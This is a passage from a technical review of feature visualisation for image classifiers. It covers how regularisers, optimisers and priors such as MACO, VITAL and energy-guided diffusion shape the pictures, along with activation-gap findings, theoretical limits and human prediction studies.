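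### Negative weights

*Probing the Probes* tests subtraction in a hidden layer of ResNet50, another ImageNet classifier. For each concept, the researchers trained a vector on 50 images with the concept and 50 without it. They then collected 50 images that this vector wrongly classified as containing the concept, and trained a second vector to detect those. The second vector could therefore learn only features that tend to accompany the concept.

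On average, the second vectors detected their concepts with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the first, and the cosine between the two was 0.62. The researchers then removed the first vector's component along the second. The original picture for "car" contained vegetation and stretches of road, which were far less prominent afterwards. This is a visual judgement based on selected examples, but it shows that changing the weights can remove a specific kind of content from a picture.

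The subtraction makes the new vector orthogonal to the second one, so activation along the second vector no longer adds to the combined response. Under the cosine objective, this activation also lowers the score, because it lengthens the activation vector without raising the combined response. If the objective had been the combined response alone, the roads and vegetation would not have affected the score. Removing a trivial direction, by contrast, would not change the ranking of images when $k = 0$.

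When an objective gives a logit a negative weight, as in "impala" minus "hartebeest", an image can lower that logit by leaving out what excites it or by adding something that inhibits it. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) studies inhibition directly by looking for images that strongly excite and inhibit the same feature at once. It splits these images into an exciting and an inhibiting part, which the feature's value alone would not reveal. The paper also warns that superposition, where a network represents several concepts with overlapping sets of units, can produce the same pattern.

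Nobody has reported whether inverse feature visualisation can recover negative weights, since Reinbold and Westermann sampled only objectives with weights of zero or more. In their ten-class network, a difference between two logits should be easier to recover than a positive mixture, because its weights add up to zero and it therefore lies entirely in the critical space. If the logits also add up to zero, the projection removes none of it.

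## Experiments that change the regulariser or the optimiser

Maximising the same logit in the same network can produce very different pictures, because the picture also depends on the regulariser and the optimiser. For a linear unit, we can calculate exactly how much each contributes.

Suppose the unit's value is $w^T v$, where $v$ holds the numbers that make up the image and $w$ holds the unit's weights. With a penalty on the image, the search maximises

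$$w^T v - \lambda\, v^T K v.$$

The matrix $K$ sets how heavily the penalty falls on each kind of image content, and $\lambda$ sets its overall strength. The gradient is $w - 2\lambda K v$, so the best image is

$$v^* = \frac{1}{2\lambda}\,K^{-1} w.$$

Let the image have just two components, a low-frequency one (broad areas of light and dark) and a high-frequency one (fine detail). The unit responds equally to both, so $w = (1, 1)$, but $K$ penalises the high-frequency component 100 times as much. The best image is then proportional to $(1, 0.01)$, with 100 times as much broad shading as fine detail. This imbalance comes entirely from the regulariser. Changing $\lambda$ only changes the contrast.

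A viewer needs to know $K$ to distinguish this unit from one with weights $(1, 0.01)$ and an even penalty. Multiplying the picture by $K$ recovers $w$ up to scale. If $w$ is zero, the picture is blank for any $K$.

A penalty also affects inverse feature visualisation. At $v^*$ the unit's own gradient is $w$, not zero, because it balances the gradient of the penalty. An inversion that looks for a zero gradient would therefore fail unless it first subtracted the penalty's gradient.

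### How the older regularisers restrict the search

Most older regularisers suppress high frequencies in some way. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) reviews them before introducing a new method.

Penalising the squared $L_2$ norm of the image, as Simonyan and colleagues did, makes $K$ the identity matrix. The best image is then proportional to $w$, so this penalty limits contrast without favouring any frequency.

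A smoothness penalty favours low frequencies. For a row of pixels, the sum of squared differences between neighbours penalises a wave with a period of $N$ pixels in proportion to $2 - 2\cos(360°/N)$. This factor is 4 for a pattern that alternates at every pixel and about 0.098 for a period of 20 pixels. If a linear unit responds equally to both, the 20-pixel wave appears in the picture about 41 times as strongly.

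Blurring the image after every step has a similar effect without an explicit penalty. If the blur keeps a fraction $b$ of a component and each step adds $\varepsilon w$, the component settles at $\varepsilon w\, b/(1-b)$. A blur that keeps 99% of a low-frequency component and 50% of a high-frequency one therefore leaves them in a ratio of 99 to 1 if $w$ is the same for both. Blurring also removes real detail such as edges, as Fel and colleagues point out. Some researchers switched to bilateral filters, which smooth an image but preserve its edges. Others smoothed only the gradient, so that fine detail could still build up if it appeared consistently in the gradient.

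Random transformations shift, rotate or rescale the image before each step, and the search maximises the average response. For a linear unit, this is the same as averaging the weights over the transformations, which blurs the weights rather than the image. If the image shifts by either zero or one pixel, a weight pattern that alternates at every pixel averages to zero, while one with a period of 20 pixels keeps 99% of its strength. A picture without fine detail may therefore come from a unit that responds to fine detail, but only at an exact position.

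Generator priors, which date from 2016, restrict the search much more. A generator is a network trained to turn a short list of numbers $z$, called a code, into a realistic image $G(z)$. The search adjusts the code instead of the pixels, so it can only return images that the generator can make. A very simple generator is $G(z) = m + zg$, where $m$ is an average photograph and $g$ is one way of varying it. The unit then determines only the number $z$, and the rest of the image comes from $m$ and $g$. If the unit is constant, the code stays where it started and the result is still a realistic image.

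### MACO

The standard Fourier method, from *Feature Visualization*, optimises the strengths of waves instead of pixels and favours low frequencies. It worked on older networks when combined with about a dozen random transformations, but Fel and colleagues report that no number of transformations makes it work on modern ones. To find out why, they used it on a vision transformer to make ten pictures for each of the thousand ImageNet classes. On average, these pictures had much more high-frequency content than ImageNet photographs. The older networks LeNet and VGG did not show this difference.

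Fel and colleagues' remedy, MACO (magnitude constrained optimisation), treats an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its peaks). MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over ImageNet and optimises only the phases. This halves the number of variables and leaves no penalty strength to tune. They justify optimising only the phases by pointing to experiments in which people were more sensitive to phase than to magnitude. They still add random noise and take random crops that cover about a quarter of the image on average.

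For a linear unit, the response is a sum over frequencies $f$,

$$w^T v = \sum_f a_f\, r_f \cos(\varphi_f - \theta_f),$$

up to a constant factor. Here $a_f$ and $\theta_f$ are the magnitude and phase of the unit's weights, $r_f$ is the fixed magnitude from ImageNet and $\varphi_f$ is the phase to be chosen. Every term is largest when $\varphi_f = \theta_f$. The picture therefore takes its phases from the unit and its magnitudes from ImageNet. A unit that responds mainly to fine detail and one that responds mainly to broad shading produce the same picture if their phases agree. Unlike with a known $K$, no calculation on the finished picture can recover the difference. If $w$ is zero, the phases stay at their starting values, and the picture is a random texture with the frequency balance of a photograph.

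Fel and colleagues tested the method on class logits, using 500 pictures and three ImageNet classifiers. The baselines were the Fourier method and direct pixel optimisation, each with ten transformations. One score measures how far a picture lies from real images of its class in the classifier's intermediate layers. Another, the FID, compares the features of a whole set of pictures with those of real photographs.

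| Score (lower is better) | Classifier | MACO | Fourier | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from class images | FlexiViT | 1,473 | 1,815 | 1,866 |
| Distance from class images | ViT | 1,097 | 1,817 | 1,920 |
| Distance from class images | ResNetV2 | 1,248 | 1,837 | 1,933 |
| FID | FlexiViT | 231 | 250 | 247 |
| FID | ViT | 242 | 258 | 269 |
| FID | ResNetV2 | 313 | 318 | 346 |

Both scores reward similarity to photographs, and MACO is designed to give its pictures the same frequency balance as photographs. Fel and colleagues excluded methods with learned priors because those methods would score well automatically. The same concern applies to MACO, though less strongly.

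A third score is less open to this concern. It measures how often six other classifiers named the intended class when shown the pictures. For pictures made from ResNetV2, the six were right 82 to 97% of the time with MACO and 20 to 64% with the Fourier method. For ViT, the ranges were 48 to 84% and 25 to 62%.

Fel and colleagues also removed the parts of MACO one at a time on FlexiViT. The complete method reached an average logit of 5.1. Without the crops and the noise, the logit rose to 11.7, but the pictures were further from real images. The Fourier method without transformations reached 12.4. The fixed magnitudes therefore seem to lower the logit only slightly, and the random transformations seem to cause most of the drop. Fel and colleagues conclude that a plausible image does not necessarily maximise the logit.

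They also tested the pictures with people. Each participant saw two versions of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and had to choose the version that would excite an output unit more. Three groups also saw pictures of that unit, made with the Fourier method, with MACO, or with MACO and a mask that hides the parts the optimisation hardly changed. A control group saw no pictures of the unit. The analysis covered 174 people, each of whom judged 19 classes on three networks.

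The odds of a correct choice were about 2.5 times as high with MACO as in the control group, and twice as high with MACO and the mask. The Fourier pictures gave no significant improvement over showing no picture. Participants found ViT harder to predict than ResNet50 or VGG16.

The task has a weakness for output units, because a participant who recognises a llama in the picture can choose the photograph that shows a llama without learning anything about how the network detects llamas. The experiment shows that MACO makes the class easier to identify and that people can use this to predict the unit's response, but not that the other details in the picture are correct.

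### VITAL

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, ICCV 2025) matches the network's responses to real photographs instead of maximising the unit. It records how strongly each channel in several layers responds to 50 random training photographs of a class, then optimises a picture until the channels' responses to it have a similar distribution. A picture with the same eye repeated forty times produces too many high values in some channels, so the method discourages repetition.

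VITAL compares two distributions by sorting their values. Suppose a channel takes the values $(5, 1, 3)$ at three positions in the generated picture, and the sorted values from the photographs average 0, 2 and 10. The largest generated value has the target 10, the middle one 2 and the smallest 0, so the targets are $(10, 0, 2)$. The loss is the mean squared difference, here 9. Because sorting ignores where in the image a value occurs, the method can produce the right parts of an object in the wrong arrangement. Görgün and colleagues report trouble with complex scenes and lost local structure, for example in a picture of a Persian cat.

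The experiment generated three pictures for every ImageNet class on each of five networks. It measured how often the network itself assigned a picture to the intended class, and how often CLIP did. CLIP is a separate model that matches images to text, so it can choose the class name that best fits a picture. The baselines included DeepInversion, which maximises the class score while using statistics of the network's features.

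| Network | Pictures | Correct according to the network | Correct according to CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| ResNet50 | DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| ResNet50 | MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| ResNet50 | Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| ResNet50 | real photographs | – | 69.1% |
| ViT-L-32 | VITAL | 89.6% | 56.0% |
| ViT-L-32 | MACO | 24.9% | 17.5% |
| ViT-L-32 | Fourier | 17.0% | 10.3% |
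| ViT-L-32 | real photographs | – | 65.8% |

MACO and the Fourier method maximise the class logit, but the network usually assigns their pictures to another class. ResNet50 classified MACO's picture of a Maltese dog as a silky terrier, and coral reef ranked second. Even when the target class has a high logit, another class can have a higher one. The random crops may add to the problem, because MACO optimises the response to parts of the picture, while the network classifies the whole picture in the test.

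MACO's scores here are far below those in Fel and colleagues' original tests, where six other classifiers recognised at least 82% of its ResNetV2 pictures. Görgün and colleagues used ResNet50, a different optimiser and pictures 224 pixels wide instead of 512. When they increased the width to 1,024 pixels, MACO's accuracy on ResNet50 fell from 29% to 2%, so picture size clearly matters. DeepInversion is sensitive to batch size. Its CLIP accuracy fell from 29.9% to 4.7% when it optimised pictures one at a time instead of in batches of 64, although ResNet50 still classified every picture correctly. Rankings of these methods therefore depend heavily on the settings used for each one.

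In one study, 58 people rated how well a picture matched a given class name and, in a separate task, described pictures without being told the class. VITAL's pictures received far more high ratings than those from the other methods. The descriptions of VITAL's pictures were also closer to the true class name, with a median text similarity more than 0.2 higher.

These results show that VITAL's pictures are recognisable, but the reference photographs are a large part of the reason. In the basic version for output units, the loss includes neither the logit nor the unit's weights, so two classifiers with the same hidden layers and different last layers would produce the same picture. Given photographs of class 4, the method could draw that class for Reinbold and Westermann's nine-class network, although the network's unit for class 4 had learned nothing about it.

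A second version also takes the unit into account, multiplying each response by a relevance score that estimates how much the response contributes to the unit's value. For the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, this largely removes the stem and leaves the cap. Görgün and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, since the whole mushroom is easier to recognise but the cap is closer to what the network uses. They use relevance scores by default for hidden units but not for output units.

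### From one image to a distribution of images

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, a preprint, replace the single picture with a distribution. Let $p(v)$ be the distribution of natural images and $s(v)$ the response under study. Among all distributions whose average response reaches a chosen level, they look for the one closest to $p$. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The solution is

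$$q_\beta(v) = \frac{p(v)\,e^{\beta s(v)}}{Z(\beta)},$$

where $Z(\beta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the response counts. At $\beta = 1$, an image gains a factor of about 7.4 in probability over another image whose response is 2 lower. No image is excluded, so Zhou and colleagues call this a soft constraint.

A common alternative is a hard threshold, which keeps only images with a response above some value, as in a search of a dataset for the images that excite a unit most. If the response has a standard normal distribution over natural images and the threshold is 3, about 83% of the images kept have responses between 3 and 3.5. Their average response is 3.28, and their distribution has a KL divergence of 6.6 from $p$. The soft constraint gives the same average with a divergence of 5.4, and its responses are spread more evenly around that average.

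Zhou and colleagues compared the two constraints on a toy two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians. They set both to the same average response, then measured how far each distribution was from $p$ and how much it changed when they raised the target slightly. Both measures use the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

| Average response | Constraint | Distance from $p$ | Change after a small rise in the target |
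|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | hard | 0.203 | 0.017 |
| 5 | soft | 0.150 | 0.013 |
| 6 | hard | 0.418 | 0.032 |
| 6 | soft | 0.314 | 0.015 |
| 7 | hard | 0.620 | 0.035 |
| 7 | soft | 0.510 | 0.019 |

The soft constraint stays closer to $p$ at every level. This must be true for KL divergence, because the soft solution is defined as the distribution closest to $p$ with that average. The toy results illustrate the theory but do not test whether the pictures explain a real network better.

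This account also covers a regularised maximum. If $p(v)$ is proportional to $e^{-\lambda v^T K v}$ and the response is $w^T v$, then at $\beta = 1$ the most probable image is $K^{-1}w/(2\lambda)$, the solution from the start of this section. However, the most probable image can look very different from a typical one.

Suppose an image $v$ has 3,072 numbers, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and the response is $u^T v$ for a vector $u$ of length 1. With $\beta = 5$, the distribution keeps its spread and its centre moves to $5u$. The most probable image, $5u$, has length 5. A typical sample has length $\sqrt{3072 + 25}$, or about 56, because it also varies in the other directions. Both have a response of about 5. Zhou and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that a sample from a standard Gaussian falls within half the typical distance of the centre, and in 3,072 dimensions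 this bound is less than one in $10^{187}$.

Whether this counts against the maximum depends on what the picture is for. Samples are the better choice for seeing the kind of image that excites the unit. But in this example the maximum shows only the unit's direction $u$, while in each sample the unrelated variation is much larger than the signal along $u$. One would have to average about 123 samples to reduce that variation to the same length as the signal.

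Zhou and colleagues draw samples for a real network using a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step they estimate the finished image, compute the response to it, and nudge the sample to raise that response. They call this energy-guided diffusion. They prove that an idealised version produces $q_\beta$, and the practical method approximates that version.

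Their main tests use features from a variant of a sparse autoencoder rather than output units. The autoencoder rewrites activations from a layer of DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. For 100 random features, they tuned three methods to reach similar activations and asked four people to rate sets of four pictures from 1 to 4 for how clearly the pictures shared a meaning. Energy-guided diffusion averaged 2.92, MACO 1.92, and DiffExplainer, which steers a diffusion model by optimising its text prompt, 1.95. Energy-guided diffusion has yet to be tested on class logits.

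### Starting points, steps and variables

Even with a fixed objective and regulariser, the optimiser affects the picture. For the linear unit, each step of plain gradient ascent multiplies each component's remaining distance from the best image by $1 - 2\varepsilon\lambda\kappa$, where $\varepsilon$ is the step size and $\kappa$ is the penalty on that component. If $2\varepsilon\lambda = 0.001$, the high-frequency component, with a penalty of 100, loses 10% of its remaining distance at each step and has practically converged after 100 steps. The low-frequency component, with a penalty of 1, still has 37% of its starting distance left after 1,000 steps, so the broad areas of light and dark in the picture come partly from the starting image. A component that affects neither the unit nor the penalty keeps its starting value.

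The starting image can also determine which of a real network's many peaks the search reaches. Published runs differ widely in length. Fel and colleagues stop after 256 steps. Reinbold and Westermann, who need images close to a peak, run 800 steps of Adam and 300 of L-BFGS on their small networks, and 3,000 steps of Adam and 500 of L-BFGS on GoogLeNet.

The choice of variables, or parametrisation, can imitate a regulariser. In the earlier example of a unit that responds equally to low and high frequencies, suppose there is no penalty, the low-frequency component equals 10 times its variable, and the high-frequency component equals its variable. The derivative for the low-frequency variable is then 10 times as large, so plain gradient ascent moves it 10 times as far. Each change in that variable is also multiplied by 10 in the image, so the ratio of low to high frequencies is 100 to 1, as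 it was with the penalty. The Fourier method gives low frequencies an early advantage in this way.

Adam changes the result again because it rescales the gradients so that both variables move equally far, which makes the ratio in the picture 10 to 1. It would give the same picture for a unit with weights $(1, 0.01)$, because only the signs of these constant gradients matter.

Reinbold and Westermann tried three parametrisations on hidden-layer filters in GoogLeNet and DenseNet: pixels, Fourier coefficients, and Fourier coefficients scaled to favour low frequencies. The choice of parametrisation notably changed the appearance of the pictures, but not the accuracy of the recovered objectives. They did not repeat this test on output units.

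If two sets of variables describe the same images and a smooth one-to-one map connects them, a gradient that is zero in one set is zero in the other, so peaks remain peaks and the critical space does not change. The search may still reach a different peak, and each of those peaks is a valid picture for the same objective. Two pictures can therefore look quite different even when they visualise the same unit or combination of units.

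MACO's phases do not satisfy this condition, because they describe only images with the prescribed magnitudes. This restriction gives the outputs fewer ways to change, so the critical space can shrink and new objectives can become trivial. For example, a unit that measured only the overall contrast of an image would have the same value for every choice of phases.

Adam's rescaling matters most for a logit that is nearly constant. In its usual form, Adam divides the gradient by the gradient's size plus about $10^{-8}$. A steady gradient of $10^{-6}$ therefore produces 99% of a full step, and one of $10^{-10}$ still produces 1%.

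In a classifier with 3,072 inputs that each have a gradient of about $10^{-6}$, every variable moves by about 5 after 500 steps with a learning rate of 0.01. If a sigmoid converts the variables into pixels, the pixels go from mid-grey to almost pure black or white, while the logit rises by only about 0.015.

An image like this has full contrast and a definite pattern, so a viewer can't see how little the unit responded. A moderate penalty on size would outweigh the tiny gradient and return the image to grey. MACO lacks this safeguard because it fixes the contrast and uses NAdam, a close relative of Adam. With any of these methods, recording the logit at the start and end of the run would show the weak response.

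### Whether the prior supplies the content

The main objection to strong regularisers is that what people recognise in the picture may come from the prior. Fel et al. and Görgün et al. avoid generators for this reason.

Zhou and colleagues' results give the objection some support, although they do not present them that way. The pictures from all three methods activated the features about equally, yet people found those from energy-guided diffusion much clearer. The extra clarity must come from how that method selects among images with similar activations, which depends mostly on the diffusion model.

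In another experiment, they guided the diffusion model with both a feature and a text prompt, and gradually increased the weight of the prompt. The feature's activation stayed between 16 and 18, while the content of the images changed substantially. Many different images can excite a feature about equally, so we cannot tell from the activation alone which of them best represents it.

Fel and colleagues defend MACO by arguing that its prior is minimal. The prior is one set of magnitudes, the same for every class, and contains no shapes or objects. If the pictures for two classes differ, the difference must come from the network or from the random parts of the procedure. This is a good answer to the worry that the prior draws the objects, but the prior still sets the balance between broad shading and fine detail, which MACO takes from ImageNet. Fel and colleagues also accept that showing a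 spurious feature, one the network relies on although it has nothing to do with the class, may require images outside the natural spectrum.

VITAL also avoids a separate generator, and defines its target using the features that photographs produce in the network under study. This defence is weaker for output units, because someone has to choose the photographs by class. Comparing the two versions of the mushroom picture is more informative than looking at either alone, because the parts that disappear have little relevance to the unit.

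Zhou and colleagues defend natural images as a reference for a different reason. An explanation has to be in a form people can understand, and they argue that translating a feature into images loses less than translating it into words. They concede that the prior can favour natural-looking images and miss unnatural patterns that affect how the network behaves.

A control experiment would separate the two contributions better than these arguments do. It would run the same procedure, with the same starting points and settings, once on the logit of interest and once on a logit known to be constant. Anything that appears in both sets of pictures comes from the method. With energy-guided diffusion, the second set would consist of ordinary samples from the diffusion model, so a realistic dog in the first set would be weak evidence about the logit unless dogs were much rarer in the second.

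## Comparisons with natural images and tests with people

An objective in the critical space can still produce a picture unlike any photograph, because being in that space means only that some change to some image would change the combined response. Membership in the space does not limit which images the optimisation can use to raise that response.

Suppose an image consists of two numbers between 0 and 1, an amount of fur $p$ and an amount of fine striping $q$. Photographs contain varying amounts of fur but no striping. A network with two classes has the logits $p + 9q$ for "cat" and $-p - 9q$ for "other". These always sum to zero, so the critical space consists of the multiples of $(1, -1)$, including the objective that raises "cat" and lowers "other". The cat logit never exceeds 1 for a photograph, but it reaches 10 for an image with full fur and full striping. Gradient ascent changes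 $q$ nine times as fast as $p$. If both start at zero, $q$ reaches its limit of 1 when $p$ is only about 0.11.

Estimating the critical space from photographs would not exclude such an objective, because the Jacobian at a photograph also contains the derivatives for changes that lead away from photographs, such as adding stripes. In a larger network, an objective might even respond only to striping. Its response would be the same for every photograph, but it would not be a trivial solution, because adding stripes would change the response. Computing the combined response for a few hundred photographs would reveal the problem, since the response would hardly vary.

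### The gap in activation

Feature visualisations usually activate units far more strongly than natural images do, as Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues observe in *Don't trust your eyes* (2024). They found a large gap in a hidden layer of ResNet-50. The gap was smaller in a version of the network trained to withstand adversarial examples, and for some units a few photographs produced slightly higher activations than the visualisations did.

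In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) compared how strongly feature visualisations and photographs activate filters in hidden layers of InceptionV1 (another name for GoogLeNet). The visualisations almost always produced about ten times the activation of the photographs that excited the same filter most.

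They also tried stopping the optimisation when a picture matched the photographs' activation. The results had much less contrast than ordinary feature visualisations, looked no more natural and showed almost no meaningful features. In the cat example, too, an image can match a photograph's activation without matching its content. If ascent from zero stops when the cat logit reaches 1, the image has a striping of 0.11 and a fur value of 0.01, whereas a photograph with the same logit has full fur.

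### Comparing activations layer by layer

If a feature visualisation of the "cat" unit shows what the unit responds to in photographs, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on the last layer of InceptionV1 because each output unit has a known target class.

They chose ten ImageNet classes at random and made ten images for each with the method from *Feature Visualization*. They compared these with ImageNet validation photographs, leaving out any that the network misclassified. For each pair of images, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation at every layer. It ranks the activations within each image and compares the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the order is identical and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Activations of (9, 4, 1, 0) and (90, 40, 10, 0) have a correlation of 1, so making all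 activations proportionally stronger does not lower the score.

Two baselines give the correlations a scale. One is the average similarity $s_{\text{same}}$ between photographs of the same class, and the other is the average similarity $s_{\text{diff}}$ between photographs of different classes. If $s_{\text{pic}}$ is the similarity between pictures and photographs of the same class, the normalised score is

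$$\frac{s_{\text{pic}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}.$$

A score of 1 means that a cat picture resembles cat photographs as closely as they resemble one another, and 0 means it resembles them no more than a pizza photograph does.

InceptionV1 has 138 layers and sublayers, the largest with 802,816 values. Geirhos and colleagues estimate that comparing all classes in full would take about 1,800 years. Even for ten classes, they calculated only every tenth same-class comparison, every hundredth different-class comparison and every fifth comparison with a picture.

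The score stayed close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures, the cosine and Pearson's correlation, led to the same conclusion. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good picture may differ from photographs in its edges and textures, but they expect it to match them in middle and later layers, whose units respond to object parts and more complex concepts. The pictures tested did not match photographs in many of the middle layers.

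A reviewer asked whether the pictures failed simply because they differ from the training images. Geirhos and colleagues recalculated both baselines with photographs from other datasets. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard classifiers lose roughly 10 to 15% accuracy on it. NINCO contains only objects outside the ImageNet classes. In both datasets, photographs of the same class still resembled one another far more than the pictures resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of dataset therefore cannot explain the result. The pictures may lie much further from ImageNet than NINCO does, as the striped image does in the cat example.

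Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. For the route from pixels to logit, the evidence supports this. It is weaker for the logit itself, which depends directly only on the last hidden layer, close to where the similarity is highest. Two images can take different routes through the early layers and still arrive at similar final features, so a picture could be right about which late features raise the logit. (Geirhos and colleagues point out that a high correlation in late layers does not prove that the routes are the same.)

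The check also compares how active the units are, not how much they contribute to the logit, so a unit that differs between a picture and a photograph lowers the score even if it has no effect on the class. Where the two baselines are close, small differences can change the normalised score a lot. Geirhos and colleagues therefore left out layers where the baselines differed by less than 0.01 and smoothed the curve over seven layers.

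The results cover ten classes, one network and one visualisation method. VITAL, which matches a network's responses to real photographs, would probably score higher, but partly because it optimises for something close to what the check measures.

### What a maximum reveals about a function

Geirhos and colleagues prove that knowing where a function is highest and lowest reveals little about its other values, unless one already knows a lot about the function. This limit is more basic than picture quality, so better pictures would not remove it.

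Geirhos and colleagues' theorems concern a response $f$ that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every image with pixel values between 0 and 1. They assume perfect feature visualisation, which returns the images with the lowest and highest responses, along with those two response values. A decoder is any rule, applied by a person or a program, that uses this information to predict $f(x)$ for other images $x$. Geirhos and colleagues consider three goals for the decoder: predicting $f(x)$ exactly, predicting it to within a chosen error, and predicting only whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

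A decoder that always predicts the value halfway between the minimum and the maximum is never wrong by more than half the range. The first theorem is that no decoder can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. For any decoder and any network, there is another network with the same visualisation for which the decoder is wrong by at least half the range on some image. The same holds if the response is known to be piecewise linear, or known to be monotone (it never falls, or never rises, as pixel values increase).

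A response to a single number $t$ shows why. Let ordinary inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and let two responses $f$ and $g$ consist of straight lines between 0, 0.5 and 1:

| Input $t$ | $f(t)$ | $g(t)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.016 | 0.784 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 0.6 | 0.216 | 0.984 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both $f$ and $g$ have their minimum at 0 and their maximum at 1, so their visualisations are identical. But ordinary inputs barely excite $f$ and excite $g$ almost fully. Any prediction made from them for $t = 0.5$ is therefore wrong by at least 0.48 for one of the two functions, and a sharper bend brings this error arbitrarily close to half the range.

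People could still tell from the visualisation which of two ordinary inputs has the higher response, because both functions rise with $t$. If the response may not be monotone, they can't reliably tell even this. For example, a third response could rise to 0.8 at $t = 0.4$, fall to 0.2 at $t = 0.6$ and then rise to 1 at $t = 1$. It has the same minimum and maximum, but it ranks the inputs between 0.4 and 0.6 in the opposite order.

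Prediction becomes possible only under much stronger assumptions:

| What one knows about the response | Predicting its value | Predicting whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or that it comes from a neural network | no | no |
| Piecewise linear or monotone | no | no |
| Convex | no, the error can be a quarter of the range | no |
| A known limit on how fast it changes | no | only if the limit is low |
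| Linear plus a constant, several inputs | no | no |
| Linear plus a constant, one input | yes | yes |
| Constant | yes | yes |

The last row includes trivial solutions with $k = 0$. Their pictures are uninformative, but the equal minimum and maximum show that the response never changes.

When a unit responds linearly to several pixels, its best image does not determine its weights, because pixel values are limited. For two pixels, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same best image as weights of 0.1 and 0.9, with both pixels at 1. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation could solve this problem, as a penalty on squared size does when pixel values have no limits. Regularisation can therefore make a linear unit's picture more informative as well as more attractive.

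The theorems show that a misleading network exists for every decoder, but not that training is likely to produce one. Geirhos and colleagues leave that question open, though they point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn. They also demonstrate that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its feature visualisations mislead. The theoretical limits also apply to collections of the photographs that activate a unit most, since these too show only what produces its strongest responses.

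### Predicting a unit's response

Experiments can show whether pictures help people understand the networks that training actually produces. Borowski and colleagues showed participants nine reference images that strongly activated a filter in a hidden layer of InceptionV1 and nine that activated it least. The participants then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the filter's activation range, and chose the one they thought would activate it strongly. The reference images were either synthetic pictures or photographs, and participants in a control condition saw none.

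In the first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 filters. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images, 92% with photographs, and close to the chance level of 50% without references. They were also more confident with photographs, and about 3.7 seconds faster on correct answers. Occasional trials tested their attention by making one of the two photographs a copy of a reference image, and they missed 2 of 180.

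A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 filters, showed no significant difference between experts and laypeople. Photographs still helped more than synthetic pictures when participants saw only one strongly activating reference image (73% correct compared with about 65%). In the first experiment, filters that researchers had picked for their clear pictures were only slightly easier than randomly chosen ones.

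Photographs may have an advantage in this task because the images to be judged are also photographs. They may also mislead people about what causes a unit to activate. If a filter responds to dogs' eyes, the photographs that excite it most will show whole dogs. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) therefore asked participants to predict the effect of a change to a photograph that strongly activated a hidden unit. Participants saw two copies, each partly covered by a square. The square reduced the activation as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other, and participants chose the copy they thought had the higher activation. This task was later reused in the MACO test.

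Four groups of 50 crowdworkers each saw a different kind of reference: synthetic pictures, photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. A fifth group of 50 saw no references. Workers had to pass practice trials and checks on their attention and speed.

| Task | Synthetic pictures | Photographs | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the more activating photograph, first experiment | 82% | 92% | near 50% |
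| Same task, second experiment, 18 reference images | 72% | 91% | not tested |
| Same task, second experiment, one reference image | about 65% | 73% | not tested |
| Choose the less harmful square | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

In the task with squares, crowdworkers were nearly equally accurate with all four kinds of reference. Two simple rules did almost as well, each giving the right answer 63% of the time. One was to always choose the copy that leaves the main object visible, and the other was to choose the copy whose square covers the less varied region. The two lead researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowdworkers, so a lack of effort does not explain the low scores.

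Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the first task on 767 hidden units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. Photographs gave about 80% accuracy and were more helpful than synthetic pictures for every network they compared, so the advantage of photographs is not specific to InceptionV1. Synthetic pictures tended to be less helpful for more accurate classifiers. They helped people more with a ResNet-50 trained to withstand adversarial examples than with the ordinary ResNet-50, but photographs were still far more helpful. Accuracy fell sharply when the two photographs people chose between came from less extreme parts of the unit's activation range.

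Geirhos and colleagues used these responses to test whether simpler units are easier to understand, as their theorems suggest. For 84 InceptionV1 units, they started gradient ascent from strongly activating photographs and measured how much the gradient turned during the first steps. People did better on units whose gradient turned less (rank correlation −0.36). The support is weak, however, because a second measure, how far the whole optimisation path strayed from a straight line, showed no relationship with people's performance.

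High accuracy may not mean that people understand the unit. In an example from *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), the least activating reference images show that a unit does not detect corn, so participants can reject a photograph of corn without knowing what the unit does detect. The paper describes a control that replaces the strongly activating images with ones that carry almost no information about the unit. If the task measures only understanding, accuracy should fall to 50%.

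Some of Borowski and colleagues' participants reported using this kind of elimination. It cannot explain the whole advantage of photographs, because the advantage also appeared when participants saw only a single strongly activating image and could not eliminate anything. But it makes the overall accuracy figures, such as 82%, an unreliable measure of how well people understand a unit.

### Tests on class outputs

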